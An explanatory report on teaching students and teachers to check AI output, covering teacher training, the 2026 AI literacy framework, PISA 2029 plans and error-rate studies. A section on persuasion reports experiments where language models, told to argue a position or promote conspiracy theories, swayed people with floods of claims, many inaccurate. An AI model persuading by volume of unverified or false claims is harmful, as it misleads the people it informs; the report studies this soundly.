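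The training mixes online and in-person teaching on how AI tools work and how to use them effectively. According to Gecker and Bynum, it is for teachers and middle and high school students, while AI for Education's *Charleston County SD Partnership in the News* says it will reach every teacher and all students from second grade up. Neither account gives the length of the course or any measure of what people learned, since the programme was just starting.

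At a session before the school year, the organisation's founder, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world". The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa". Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone whose students trust these tools too much.

The demonstration is a memorable way to show that AI makes mistakes, but the audience could see them only because they already knew how to spell Egypt. A class might conclude that AI errors look like gibberish, when a wrong date in a history answer looks just like a right one. The demonstration also depends on the tool drawing maps badly, and by next year a newer image generator may draw a perfect one. It would work better alongside a fluent answer that its own source contradicts, such as the AI Overview that incorrectly described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon. Adding a true answer that sounds odd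 would reveal which students had merely learned to reject everything.

The student course goes further than the map. It uses the example of a student who asks a chatbot for help with a research paper, and explains that the chatbot may cite nonexistent studies as if they were real. The course advises students to "always verify any factual information" from generative AI, especially for classwork.

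General warnings like this haven't worked well. Similar advice mainly made the Estonian students reject more right answers. A full course may do better, and Charleston could test this by having students judge a mix of right and wrong answers before and after it. Ray Knauer, a high school teacher who attended the summer training, already worries that students may either fear AI or turn to it too readily, and plans to start class discussions with examples of AI bias and fabrication.

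### How many teachers have had training

Six in ten American teachers have used AI for work, according to a poll reported in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). Slightly more than half said their students didn't use it in class at all. At least one teacher in ten must therefore have used AI for work but have students who don't use it in class, and those students may still be reading worksheets that a chatbot wrote.

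More teachers are receiving training on generative AI. In October 2024, 58% of teachers told Education Week's research centre that they had received none. Heubeck (2026) reports in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* that the share fell to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% the following winter. In the winter survey, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% were receiving ongoing training. Most of the remaining 27% or so had presumably attended just one session.

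School districts report similar results. About half said they had offered teachers some training on generative AI by autumn 2024, according to eSchool News' *More districts eye AI training for teachers* (2025), which draws on a national panel run by the research organisation RAND and the Center on Reinventing Public Education. A district can count as having offered training even if few of its teachers attended.

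Attendance at training is weak evidence that teachers learned to check an answer. Schools often begin by showing teachers how AI can save time on tasks such as planning lessons and writing emails to parents. Anthony Salutari, a high school principal in Connecticut, told Heubeck that moving from there to teaching and learning had been harder. Of the educators who had received training by October 2024, 41% rated it poor or mediocre and only 18% good or excellent. Training may have improved since then, but in a survey of 651 teachers in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager.

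New teachers may arrive better prepared. Klein's *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (2026) reports that most American teacher education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI. That instruction could be anything from one seminar to a whole course.

Educators feel confident that they can teach about AI, according to Vilcarino's *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?* (2026). But teaching about AI includes much besides checking its output, such as privacy and how to write prompts. Confidence is also a weak sign of skill here, since teachers who felt sure they could identify ChatGPT's essays were no more accurate than their colleagues.

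Teachers are less confident about their students. In early 2026, 61% of elementary school educators said their students struggled "a lot" to tell AI-generated content from other content, compared with 44% in middle schools and 38% in high schools, according to Vilcarino's *Schools Play Game of Media Literacy Catch-Up as AI Use Rises* (2026). These are teachers' impressions of whether students can recognize AI-generated content, not whether they can judge if it is true. Older students may be better at this, or high school teachers may see fewer of their students' mistakes.

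Deepfakes are a particular gap in teachers' preparation. Banerji (2026) reported in November, in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, that many educators know little about the risk. In an earlier survey of more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders, 67% believed that a deepfake had misled their students, but only 9% said that one had misled them personally (Education Week, 2024). Adults may well be harder to fool, but the 9% excludes anyone who was misled and never found out. Teachers who take that figure as proof that they can't be fooled are likely to skip training on deepfakes.

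### When the teacher is the one checking

A mistake in a teacher's material does more damage than the same mistake in a student's homework because it affects a whole class instead of one student. If a chatbot puts a wrong answer in a quiz key, the teacher marks down everyone who got the question right. Students also have little reason to doubt a handout from their teacher.

Suppose an AI system gets one quiz answer in 50 wrong. A 20-question quiz has about a one in three chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and a department that makes 40 such quizzes in a year will get about 16 wrong answers. If its teachers catch three-quarters of them, four reach students, but if they skim the quizzes and catch only a quarter, 12 reach students. These rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on the subject, the AI system and the teacher.

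Good evidence on the real rates would come from a study that counted the errors in AI-written material and recorded how many teachers found. In the main recent review of the field, from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford examined 52 studies that measured the effects of AI in education, 12 of them on tools for educators. The findings they describe concern teachers' time, the quality of plans and feedback, and student outcomes, rather than these rates. They included only randomized trials and quasi-experiments, so even a careful audit of errors in quizzes wouldn't have qualified.

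Still, some of these trials bear on how closely teachers check AI output. In an English trial by Roy and colleagues, teachers used AI mainly to write questions and quizzes. They spent less time preparing lessons, and the researchers detected no decline in the quality of the lesson plans. That is encouraging, but a well-organised plan pitched at the right level can still contain a false statement, and a single wrong date may barely affect its overall quality rating.

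A more worrying result comes from Türkiye, where Sungu and colleagues gave secondary school teachers an AI tool that could help with many parts of their work. The teachers mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their students became less motivated and somewhat less confident, even though nobody had told them their teachers were using AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had been performing below the median.

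Weaker teachers may have passed on bad material because they couldn't recognise it, but the trial doesn't establish this. As Walker and colleagues point out, the researchers did not vary how much the teachers revised. The teachers may also have planned less carefully once they had the tool, or taught with less conviction when they hadn't written the lesson themselves. Any of these would be a reason for a school to monitor the effects on students as well as the hours its teachers save.

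The same review describes an American trial in a different setting, where tutors received AI suggestions during their sessions on what to say next. Their students learned more, and the gains were largest among students of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors. A tutor can judge a single suggestion against the student's last answer and see at once whether it helped, which takes much less knowledge and patience than checking a week's worth of worksheets.

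Teachers can also check feedback on students' work fairly easily, because they have the work to compare it with. In a university trial by Lu and colleagues, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave better feedback, and nearly twice as much of it, without spending more time. Students' revisions scored higher, but their results on a later test were not significantly better. The assistants had to decide which suggestions to use, so the trial partly tested how well they could check them.

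In another study in the review, human tutors read every message from an AI tutor before it went to a student. No school could do that for all its AI use, but recording what reviewers change would be an easy way for a school to learn what kinds of mistakes its tools make.

Teachers have a big advantage over students because they usually know the subject. A history teacher who asks a chatbot for a worksheet on the Battle of Lexington will probably catch the claim that a British soldier fired first. A geography teacher covering the same class might not, and elementary school teachers teach nearly every subject. Teachers working outside their own field are in much the same position as the statistics learners who rarely reported their chatbot's errors.

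The most reliable way to check a quiz is to answer the questions before looking at the key, because someone who reads the key first will tend to see how each answer could be right. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that people do better to judge before they see the AI's advice. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Islam and colleagues with 42 American undergraduates. Students who had to answer on their own before consulting AI rated it as less credible than did those who could use it freely. Students told to verify the AI's output gave ratings that did not differ significantly from those of the free users. The trial is only a hint that the order matters, because it divided very few students into three groups and lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

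Solving an AI-generated quiz to check it uses up some of the time that AI saves. If a teacher needs 45 minutes to write a quiz by hand, but only 5 to generate one and 20 to solve it, checking reduces the saving from 40 minutes to 20. That is still worthwhile, and solving the quiz also shows the teacher which questions are ambiguous or too hard. For a factual reading passage, the teacher can trace the few claims the lesson depends on and compare the passage with a textbook to see what it leaves out.

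### What makes a source credible

Teaching students to check AI-generated content requires more than being able to check it. Michigan Public reports that Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, has students ask ChatGPT to describe an animal's appearance and habitat, then verify the description with reliable sources. This is a good first exercise because reference works mostly agree about animals. But students who check claims about the minimum wage will quickly find two respectable-looking sources that disagree, and will ask the teacher which one to believe.

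Advice for teachers tends to leave out how to judge a source's credibility. *3 Ways Teachers Can Help Students Think Critically About AI* (Vilcarino, 2026) suggests that students ask whether the AI's sources are credible and recommends comparing its answer with other online sources. Students can follow this advice and still not know what makes one source more credible than another.

*The Problem With Perspective* (2024), a study of how students and teachers discussed credibility in two government classrooms, found that lateral reading lessons taught the moves, such as leaving the page and searching for its owner, but not what makes a source credible. When the classes turned to a source's perspective, the discussion went wrong. Two classrooms can't show how common the problem is, but it could plausibly happen in others.

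Suppose a class looks up minimumwage.com and discovers that a public relations firm is behind it. One student says the site is biased, and another replies that everybody has a perspective, including the government office that publishes wage statistics. Both are right, but a teacher who ends the discussion there teaches the class to trust the firm and the statistics office equally. A teacher who instead tells students to avoid any source with a perspective will have trouble explaining why they should trust the American Academy of Pediatrics, which openly campaigns for children's health.

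The teacher then needs to turn the discussion to how a source's perspective might affect this particular claim. The firm works for restaurants, so it has a financial reason to exaggerate the harm from higher wages. The statistics office may face political pressure, but it publishes its methods, and economists with differing views use its figures and would complain about a bad one. Paediatricians know a lot about children's health, and their commitment to it gives them no obvious reason to misreport a vaccine trial. Students can then ask what the next source knows, what it stands to gain and who would catch its mistakes.

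Chatbots make it harder to teach students to recognize a source's perspective. A chatbot keeps an even tone when it repeats a lobbyist's argument, so students may decide that it, unlike other sources, has no perspective. If they equate sounding neutral with being credible, they will trust the chatbot more than the website it copied from.

None of this fits easily into a training session about AI tools. Jonathan Broersma, a fifth-grade teacher and assistant technology director at a school in Wyoming, has tried a more promising approach that starts from something teachers already have to teach. Wyoming expects its graduates to be able to identify and use credible sources. According to Vilcarino's report on media literacy, Broersma and other teachers discussed when AI counts as credible under that standard and when it needs extra scrutiny. It would help to give teachers a few real sources to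 disagree about, because those who have argued over the statistics office will be better prepared when a student brings it up.

### Whether the training reaches students

Utah has trained teachers on a much larger scale. Matt Winters, the state's AI education specialist, led training for more than 7,000 teachers over the past year, almost a third of all public school teachers in Utah. The training begins with how AI works, including bias, fabrication and privacy, and teachers can then go on to training in particular tools. A separate team of eight travelled around the state and gave more than 150 sessions, with a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider. That is at most about $3,300 a session, so distance and cost needn't exclude rural schools.

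The American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, has joined with large AI companies to set up the National Academy for AI Instruction, which held its first session in New York in March 2026 and hopes to reach 400,000 teachers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also offer schools training in their own tools. The companies know these tools well, but they benefit when teachers use them more. A school should therefore look at how much of a course covers checking the output and deciding when not to use AI.

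The Southern Regional Education Board (SREB, 2026) recommends training in phases, with school leaders attending alongside teachers. The first phase covers administrative work, basic planning and making resources. Teachers need to learn how to check those resources in the same phase, or they will have months of unchecked worksheets before the next one begins.

These programmes can be compared with two earlier ones whose organisers did test students.

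| Programme | Training for teachers | Lessons for students | Evidence on students' checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, Nebraska | Researchers trained six teachers | Six lessons of 50 minutes | Higher scores than untaught classes |
| CTRL-F, Canada | Two-hour workshop for 80 teachers | About seven hours | More lateral reading than in untaught classes |
| Charleston | Online and in person | Online and in person | No results in the accounts of its launch |
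| Utah | Basics of AI, then particular tools | Not part of the teacher training | None in Gecker and Bynum's report |

The Lincoln and Canadian trials are the best evidence here that training teachers can lead to better checking by students. However, the teachers received finished lessons as well as training, and the comparison classes received neither, so neither trial isolates the effect of the training. Both trials took place before ChatGPT, so their teachers did not have to explain a source that gives a different answer each time. In both programmes, teachers learned to teach particular lessons and then taught them, whereas a teacher who attends a general session on AI still has to invent the lessons.

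Asking teachers whether they liked the training won't show whether it worked. In one of the trials that Walker and colleagues reviewed, 50 student teachers in Germany analysed physics data with either a chatbot or Excel. Those with the chatbot enjoyed it more and thought it more effective, but they learned no more than those with Excel. A district that relies on satisfaction surveys after an AI workshop could likewise overestimate how much teachers learned.

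A district that plans to train all its teachers could get much better evidence of whether the training helps students check AI answers, at little extra cost. It could give every teacher the same lessons to teach on checking AI answers, then train a randomly chosen half of the teachers in the autumn and the rest in the spring. In January, before the second group started training, both groups' students would judge a mix of true and false chatbot answers, with access to the web. Because all the students would have had the same lessons, any difference between the groups would come from the teachers' training.

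The trial would have to be large, since students in a class share a teacher and tend to resemble one another. If classes have 25 students and 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes, the district would need about 72 classes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need only about 17 per group to detect an effect of 0.42, the average for lessons on judging sources, but training is likely to add less than that when teachers in the comparison group already have the lessons. A district the size of Charleston could probably find 144 classes, but many smaller districts would have to join together.

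## The 2026 AI literacy framework and the PISA 2029 test

The European Commission and the OECD published an AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026, after releasing a draft in May 2025. It gives teachers who have to invent their own lessons on checking AI output an international document to start from. CodeAI, an education organisation formerly called Code.org, managed the project. No country has to follow the framework. Its German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), expects and recommends adaptation to local conditions.

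The English text of the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) divides AI literacy into four domains with 19 competences in all.

| Domain | Competences | Example of what students learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject AI output |
| Create with AI | 4 | Use feedback from generative AI to refine their work |
| Manage AI | 4 | Decide whether a task calls for AI at all |
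| Shape AI | 4 | Evaluate an AI system against set criteria |

Only the first example in the table is mainly about checking what an AI system produces. Checking also appears elsewhere, such as in a research project under "Manage AI" in which students may let AI summarise sources but must verify the claims themselves. Other competences cover topics such as energy use, copyright and bias.

Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft framework. They wanted a flexible classroom resource, not another school subject. The developers added a description of what students should achieve at three levels of each competence. They also put more emphasis on reflection, wellbeing and deciding when not to use AI.

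The draft had 22 competences, and its fourth domain was "Designing AI". Anyone looking up these details could easily get the wrong version. *AILit Framework* (Romano, 2026), a page on a European Union website updated the day after the launch, still gives 22 competences, while the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* gives 19. Both are official European sites, so a student couldn't settle the question by checking who published each page and would have to count the competences in the final text.

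### Accept, revise or reject

The main competence on checking, the third in the "Engage with AI" domain, is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected." The final text has no separate requirements for primary and secondary students. Its three levels are not tied to ages or grades, as Rostan points out in *Your AILit Framework is Here!* A 15-year-old who has never checked an AI answer could therefore start at the basic level. The table follows the wording on the AILit Framework's interactive site.

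| Level | What students should be able to do | Suggested activity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Understand why AI output needs verifying and recognise how they can verify it themselves | Compare an AI solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught |
| Intermediate | Verify accuracy and relevance, using trusted sources and the requirements of the task | Check AI recommendations of local restaurants for a tourist's itinerary |
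| Advanced | Assess output and justify accepting, revising or rejecting it | Check AI interpretations of a historical event against primary or secondary sources, then argue for one |

A student who rejects every AI answer doesn't meet this competence, since accepting a sound answer is one of the three decisions. Revising is useful when only part of an answer is wrong. For example, the student who checked the AI Overview about Artemis II could keep most of the sentence and change only the claim that the spacecraft would orbit the Moon.

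The activities also require different kinds of checking. Students need subject knowledge to check the maths problem. For the restaurants, they first look for other sources to see whether the AI's information is out of date or invented, then use their knowledge of their town to decide whether a visitor would like the place. In the history activity, they have to defend their choice, so the teacher can hear how they made it.

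But the competence doesn't explain the hardest part of the intermediate level. Students must consult "trusted sources", and many students don't know which sources deserve trust. A restaurant's website, for example, is a good source for its opening hours but a poor one for the quality of its food. A teacher who has only this table must find examples and work out the steps.

### An official lesson on ocean acidification

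*Bringing AI Literacy to Life* (Shanshory, 2026) describes the two sample lessons that accompany the framework. In the primary lesson, students learn that AI works from data and probabilities by helping a bot sort images. Only the secondary lesson is about verifying information.

The AILit Framework's secondary lesson, described in the teacher's guide *AI Literacy in Practice*, is for grades 7 to 10 and takes one or two class periods. The class begins by comparing two scientific diagrams and discussing which one AI made. In an online activity, students write prompts, evaluate and improve what the AI produces, and cite relevant sources. Afterwards they discuss why an AI system might produce a wrong formula or a fake citation, and each student describes one AI error and how they corrected it. In an optional assignment, students make a scientific poster with AI and explain how they ensured its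 accuracy.

The guide mentions ocean acidification as a possible topic. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain it for a poster, and the answer includes this equation for what happens when carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater:

CO₂ + H₂O → H₂CO₂

The student counts three oxygen atoms on the left but only two on the right, so the equation must be wrong. The product should be carbonic acid, H₂CO₃. Counting atoms wouldn't catch every mistake, however. If the chatbot had written CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂, the equation would balance, but it is a simplified equation for photosynthesis. To notice that, the student would need to recognise the products or check a textbook.

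The chatbot also writes that a fall in the water's pH from 8.2 to 8.1 makes it about 1% more acidic. The fall actually means about 26% more hydrogen ions, because the pH scale is logarithmic and 10 to the power of 0.1 is about 1.26. Anyone who treats pH as an ordinary number would think the chatbot's figure looks right. Many students in grades 7 to 10 haven't learned about logarithms, so they would have to look up the change in acidity in a reliable source. Finally, the student searches for the exact title of an article the chatbot cited, doesn't find it, and replaces it with a source they have read.

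The teacher's guide prepares students for some of this. It reminds them that better prompts don't guarantee accuracy and that they need scientific knowledge to detect errors. It doesn't list the steps for checking whether a citation is real, so a teacher would have to add them.

Two of the exercises could also teach the wrong habit. One asks students which diagram AI made, which directs their attention to the diagram's origin instead of its accuracy. The other asks them to describe an error their chatbot made. A student whose chatbot made no mistakes has nothing to write, and may "correct" something that was right. A teacher could fix this by asking for one claim the student checked and what they decided, which would give credit for accepting a true statement.

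### A test with a simulated web

The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy as part of PISA in 2029. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run that round in more than 90 countries and economies. Reading will be the main subject, and media and AI literacy will be the "innovative domain", an extra subject that changes with each round.

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the plans for the PISA 2029 test. The test covers five competences: using digital tools, analysing and evaluating content, creating content, working with others online, and acting ethically. In the draft, experts recommend spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it. In an hour-long test, that would leave 15 minutes for all the questions on judging content, including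 advertising, persuasion and AI errors.

Some tasks will be short, with multiple-choice or brief written answers. In longer ones, students will work on a simulated computer with tools such as a browser, a chat program and AI systems. The draft includes a worked example of a long task, in which the student plays a journalist:

1. A manager sends a chat message with a link to a trending news story and asks the student to verify it before the newspaper decides whether to publish.
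2. The student reads the story in the simulated browser, opens a new tab and types in search terms.
3. The browser shows a list of results, and the student opens some of them. Some pages have details about the author or publisher, which the student can also look up.
4. The student replies that the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, gives the address of at least one supporting source, and adds the information that led to the verdict.

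Several parts of the reply need separate scores, because a student could reach the right verdict with a bad source or find a good source and misread it. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues also want rules for evaluating the sequence of actions a student takes. These could distinguish a student who investigated the story from one who guessed correctly, which the classroom experiments with chatbots mostly couldn't do. The draft doesn't yet contain a marking scheme.

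The draft contains provisional descriptions of three levels. For analysing and evaluating, students at the lowest level use basic strategies, such as considering who wrote something. Those at the middle level are familiar with lateral reading and notice when accurate information is presented misleadingly. Those at the highest level compare diverse, credible sources and consider how their own beliefs may affect their judgement. Elsewhere in the draft, the developers expect competent students to trace an AI system's claims back to the original sources.

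The draft test is more specific than the teaching framework about how to check content, so a teacher who wants to know what good checking looks like would learn more from the test plans. None of the framework's 19 competences mentions lateral reading by name, though several of its activities could include it.

The test will probably use a simulated web, so its designers will decide what students can find. If every search leads to a helpful page, students won't have to deal with useless results like those one of Wineburg and McGrew's historians got, and their scores will overstate how well they search.

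The manager's message also tells students to verify the story and may list the steps. That is fairer to students who are new to this kind of task, but it means the task measures whether they can check a story when asked. Before the CTRL-F lessons, Canadian students often preferred the right strategies but rarely used them. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recognise a similar problem with short questions, where students may choose an answer that doesn't match what they would do. They hope giving students more freedom in the long tasks will help.

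The example task is about a news story with a publisher. A separate task with a chatbot's answer would better test what students need now, especially if the answer included a real link that didn't support it. One of the proposed short tasks, "Flag the Ad/AI", asks students whether an image is an advertisement or AI-generated, and why. If they can only look at the image, the task will measure only surface inspection.

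The test will also need enough accurate stories that students can't score well by distrusting every story without checking. The three possible verdicts in the example make accurate stories easy to include, and PISA could then report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

The plans may still change. ACER's chief executive, Lisa Rodgers, expects a field trial in 2028 before the main survey in 2029, according to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*. The developers will revise the levels after a pilot study and the field trial. The 2025 PISA results came out in September 2026, so on a similar schedule the first results on media and AI literacy would come out in 2030.

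### What schools have to teach

Wineburg told Hess in the interview *Are You Digitally Smarter Than a 5th Grader?* that Illinois, California and New Jersey had passed curriculum mandates on information literacy, and that about 15 other states were considering legislation.

Illinois law has required every public high school to teach a unit on media literacy since the 2022–23 school year. The unit must cover topics including the trustworthiness of sources and how authors construct messages for an audience. The law doesn't give a procedure for checking a claim or set a number of hours, so one school might spend two weeks on the unit and another a single afternoon.

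Years before ChatGPT appeared, Estonia's national curriculum included a compulsory course of 35 lessons on media and influence for upper secondary students. The course aimed to teach them to tell facts from opinions and reliable information from doubtful information. Its 35 lessons leave much more room for practice than the six in the whole Lincoln programme.

Since autumn 2025, schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight lessons on AI a year. These lessons cover AI as a whole, so only some of them can go to checking AI output. A required number of lessons also doesn't by itself set an aim or a procedure for checking. Even so, a Beijing school that spent half of its AI lessons on checking would exceed Lincoln's total within two years.

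### Telling students to be careful

In October 2024, Wineburg and Ziv criticised American state guidance on AI for not explaining how to evaluate a chatbot's responses. Washington's guidance, for example, tells students to "critically evaluate" them for bias. They compare this to telling learner drivers to be cautious without teaching them to signal and check their blind spots before overtaking. They make a similar complaint about guidance in California, Oregon and North Carolina, which also warns that AI can be biased and inaccurate.

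Besides web searches, they suggest comparing a chatbot's response with the Wikipedia entry on the same subject. Wikipedia requires sources for its claims, and each entry has a "Talk" page where editors argue about the evidence and students can read why a disputed sentence changed. A chatbot's answer has no such public record.

They wrote before the international framework existed, and it addresses part of their objection. Its activities give students something specific to check and sometimes sources to check it against, such as primary sources. But the phrase "trusted sources" has much the same weakness as "critically evaluate", because students must already know how to recognise a trusted source.

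Defenders of such documents can argue that a framework should set goals and leave the method to schools. A mathematics teacher and a history teacher need different procedures, and so do schools with and without a computer for every student. Methods also go out of date. If a government had made the CRAAP checklist compulsory in 2010, schools might have had to keep teaching it after better evidence for lateral reading appeared. The people who commented on the draft asked for flexibility, which would have been hard to reconcile with a detailed international procedure.

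This is a good argument against making one procedure compulsory, but it doesn't justify leaving procedures out of optional material. Schools can already ignore or change the official lesson on scientific posters, so adding four steps for tracing a citation would not limit their freedom. Teachers who know a better method could use it. The others, including the many with little or no training in AI, would have something they could teach right away. The teachers in the Lincoln and Canadian trials also had finished lessons to work from.

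Wineburg and Ziv's organisation writes such lessons, but their point about drivers still holds. A reminder to be careful may help someone who already knows how to check a blind spot, but a beginner won't know how to act on it.

### Whether the requirements work

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the international framework or the requirements in Illinois, Estonia or Beijing have made students better at checking AI answers. The framework is less than six months old. A school's compliance with the older requirements would show only that it taught the subject. The need for better evidence is one of the reasons for the new PISA test, according to Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*.

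PISA will be able to compare students' scores with what they and their schools report about lessons on media and AI. This will be more informative than the 2025 comparison with science scores, because the new test will measure checking directly. But students' reports of their lessons may be inaccurate, and countries with compulsory lessons differ from others in many ways. If Estonia does well, its media course may be part of the reason, but its strong schools may be too, since Estonian students also tend to do well in reading and science.

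A country could learn more by comparing its own students before and after a change in the curriculum. PISA probably won't provide that comparison, because its innovative domain changes each time, so the 2029 test may not be repeated in 2033. A government that plans to introduce compulsory lessons on checking AI-generated content would need to test a sample of students first, keep the tasks secret, and give the same tasks to students of the same age a few years later. Introducing the lessons in randomly chosen districts first would help separate their effect from that of changes in AI systems and in students' experience with them.

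## Whether checking can keep pace with better and more persuasive AI

The first PISA results on media and AI literacy are due around 2030, and the AI systems students use will have changed many times by then. As AI becomes more persuasive, its errors become easier to believe. It also makes fewer errors as it becomes more accurate, so students have to examine more answers to find one. As it solves harder problems, fewer people can check its answers.

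### Persuasion by weight of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position and measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale. They also rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated closely with those of professionals (*r* = 0.84).

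Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than that instruction.

About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but most changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. They also estimated the effect of combining everything that increased persuasion.

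| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 1 | between 6 and 7 |

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. A long list of claims can therefore persuade people whether or not the claims are true.

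*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compares AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as those debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

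People could barely tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked to a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. This is further evidence against telling students to check whatever sounds wrong.

When a student asks a chatbot about photosynthesis, by contrast, nobody has told the chatbot to win an argument. AI's effect on opinions also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

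Checking each claim may not be enough protection against one-sided arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When GPT-4o was told to argue for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points. When GPT-4o was also told to use only accurate arguments, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief still rose by about 4.6 points.

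Source tracing offers little protection against that remaining rise because it tends to miss what an answer leaves out. In the experiments without the accuracy instruction, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. So people can recover from being misled, but they need to be given the correction.

### How often chatbots are wrong now

In early 2024, workshop participants tested five language models on basic election questions and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to Fortune (2024). Error rates in 2026 are lower in most tests, but the tests use methods too different to calculate a rate of improvement.

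For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, researchers asked seven chatbots real voters' questions before the November 2026 midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes McQue's NPR story about the results, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

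*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June on voting in ten states. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

| Test | Questions | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | 13.9% wrong or outdated |
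| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting in ten states, in English | 12% wrong or outdated, and another 16% incomplete or unclear |
| Forum AI, published in May | Elections | nearly 36% with at least one factual error |

Part of the gap arises because Forum AI counts a long answer with one wrong date as a failure, even if the rest is right. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates as high as 48% for basic information in AI-generated voter guides, but 48% is the top of the range, not an average.

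The chatbots also differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the October test, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in the apps people normally use than through a developer interface, which they used for five of their six models.

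None of these tests covered ordinary homework, which is probably easier because many of the facts it asks for, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, don't change. Voting rules vary between states and change often, and de la Fuente and colleagues chose some of their states because the rules had recently changed. But the language of the question may matter in school too. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English, and all six models did worse in Spanish. A student who uses a chatbot in Spanish may therefore have more to check than a classmate who asks the same thing in English.

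### When the answer key is wrong

Checking an answer against an expert's solution works only if the expert is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and programming, on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of the problems in about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 final answers right.

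The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

When an AI system and an answer key disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Chandra and colleagues resolved such a disagreement by rechecking the physics. A teacher whose key disagrees with a student's AI-assisted solution should do the same before marking the solution wrong.

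The other agents made many real mistakes, and one solved only 21 problems with web access. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and its errors were subtle. In one, it used starting data from a published paper instead of the data the problem specified. Students at any level can look for that kind of mistake by comparing the numbers in a solution with those in the question. Finding a wrong step in a long derivation is much harder.

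Most teachers can still easily check AI answers to school problems, but the physicists' experience suggests that studying a subject for longer will not always be enough to catch AI's mistakes.

### What doubt costs when errors are rare

A lesson that only adds suspicion does more harm as AI makes fewer errors, and the Estonian experiment by Puppart and Aru illustrates how much more. Students who read the longer text, with its warnings, accepted fewer wrong answers than those who read the short text (48.68% versus 55.88%) but rejected more right ones (36.84% versus 19.12%).

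The share of answers that students misjudge is

(share of answers that are wrong × over-reliance) + (share that are right × under-reliance)

With half of the answers wrong, as in the experiment:

Longer text: 0.5 × 48.68 + 0.5 × 36.84 = 42.8%

Short text: 0.5 × 55.88 + 0.5 × 19.12 = 37.5%

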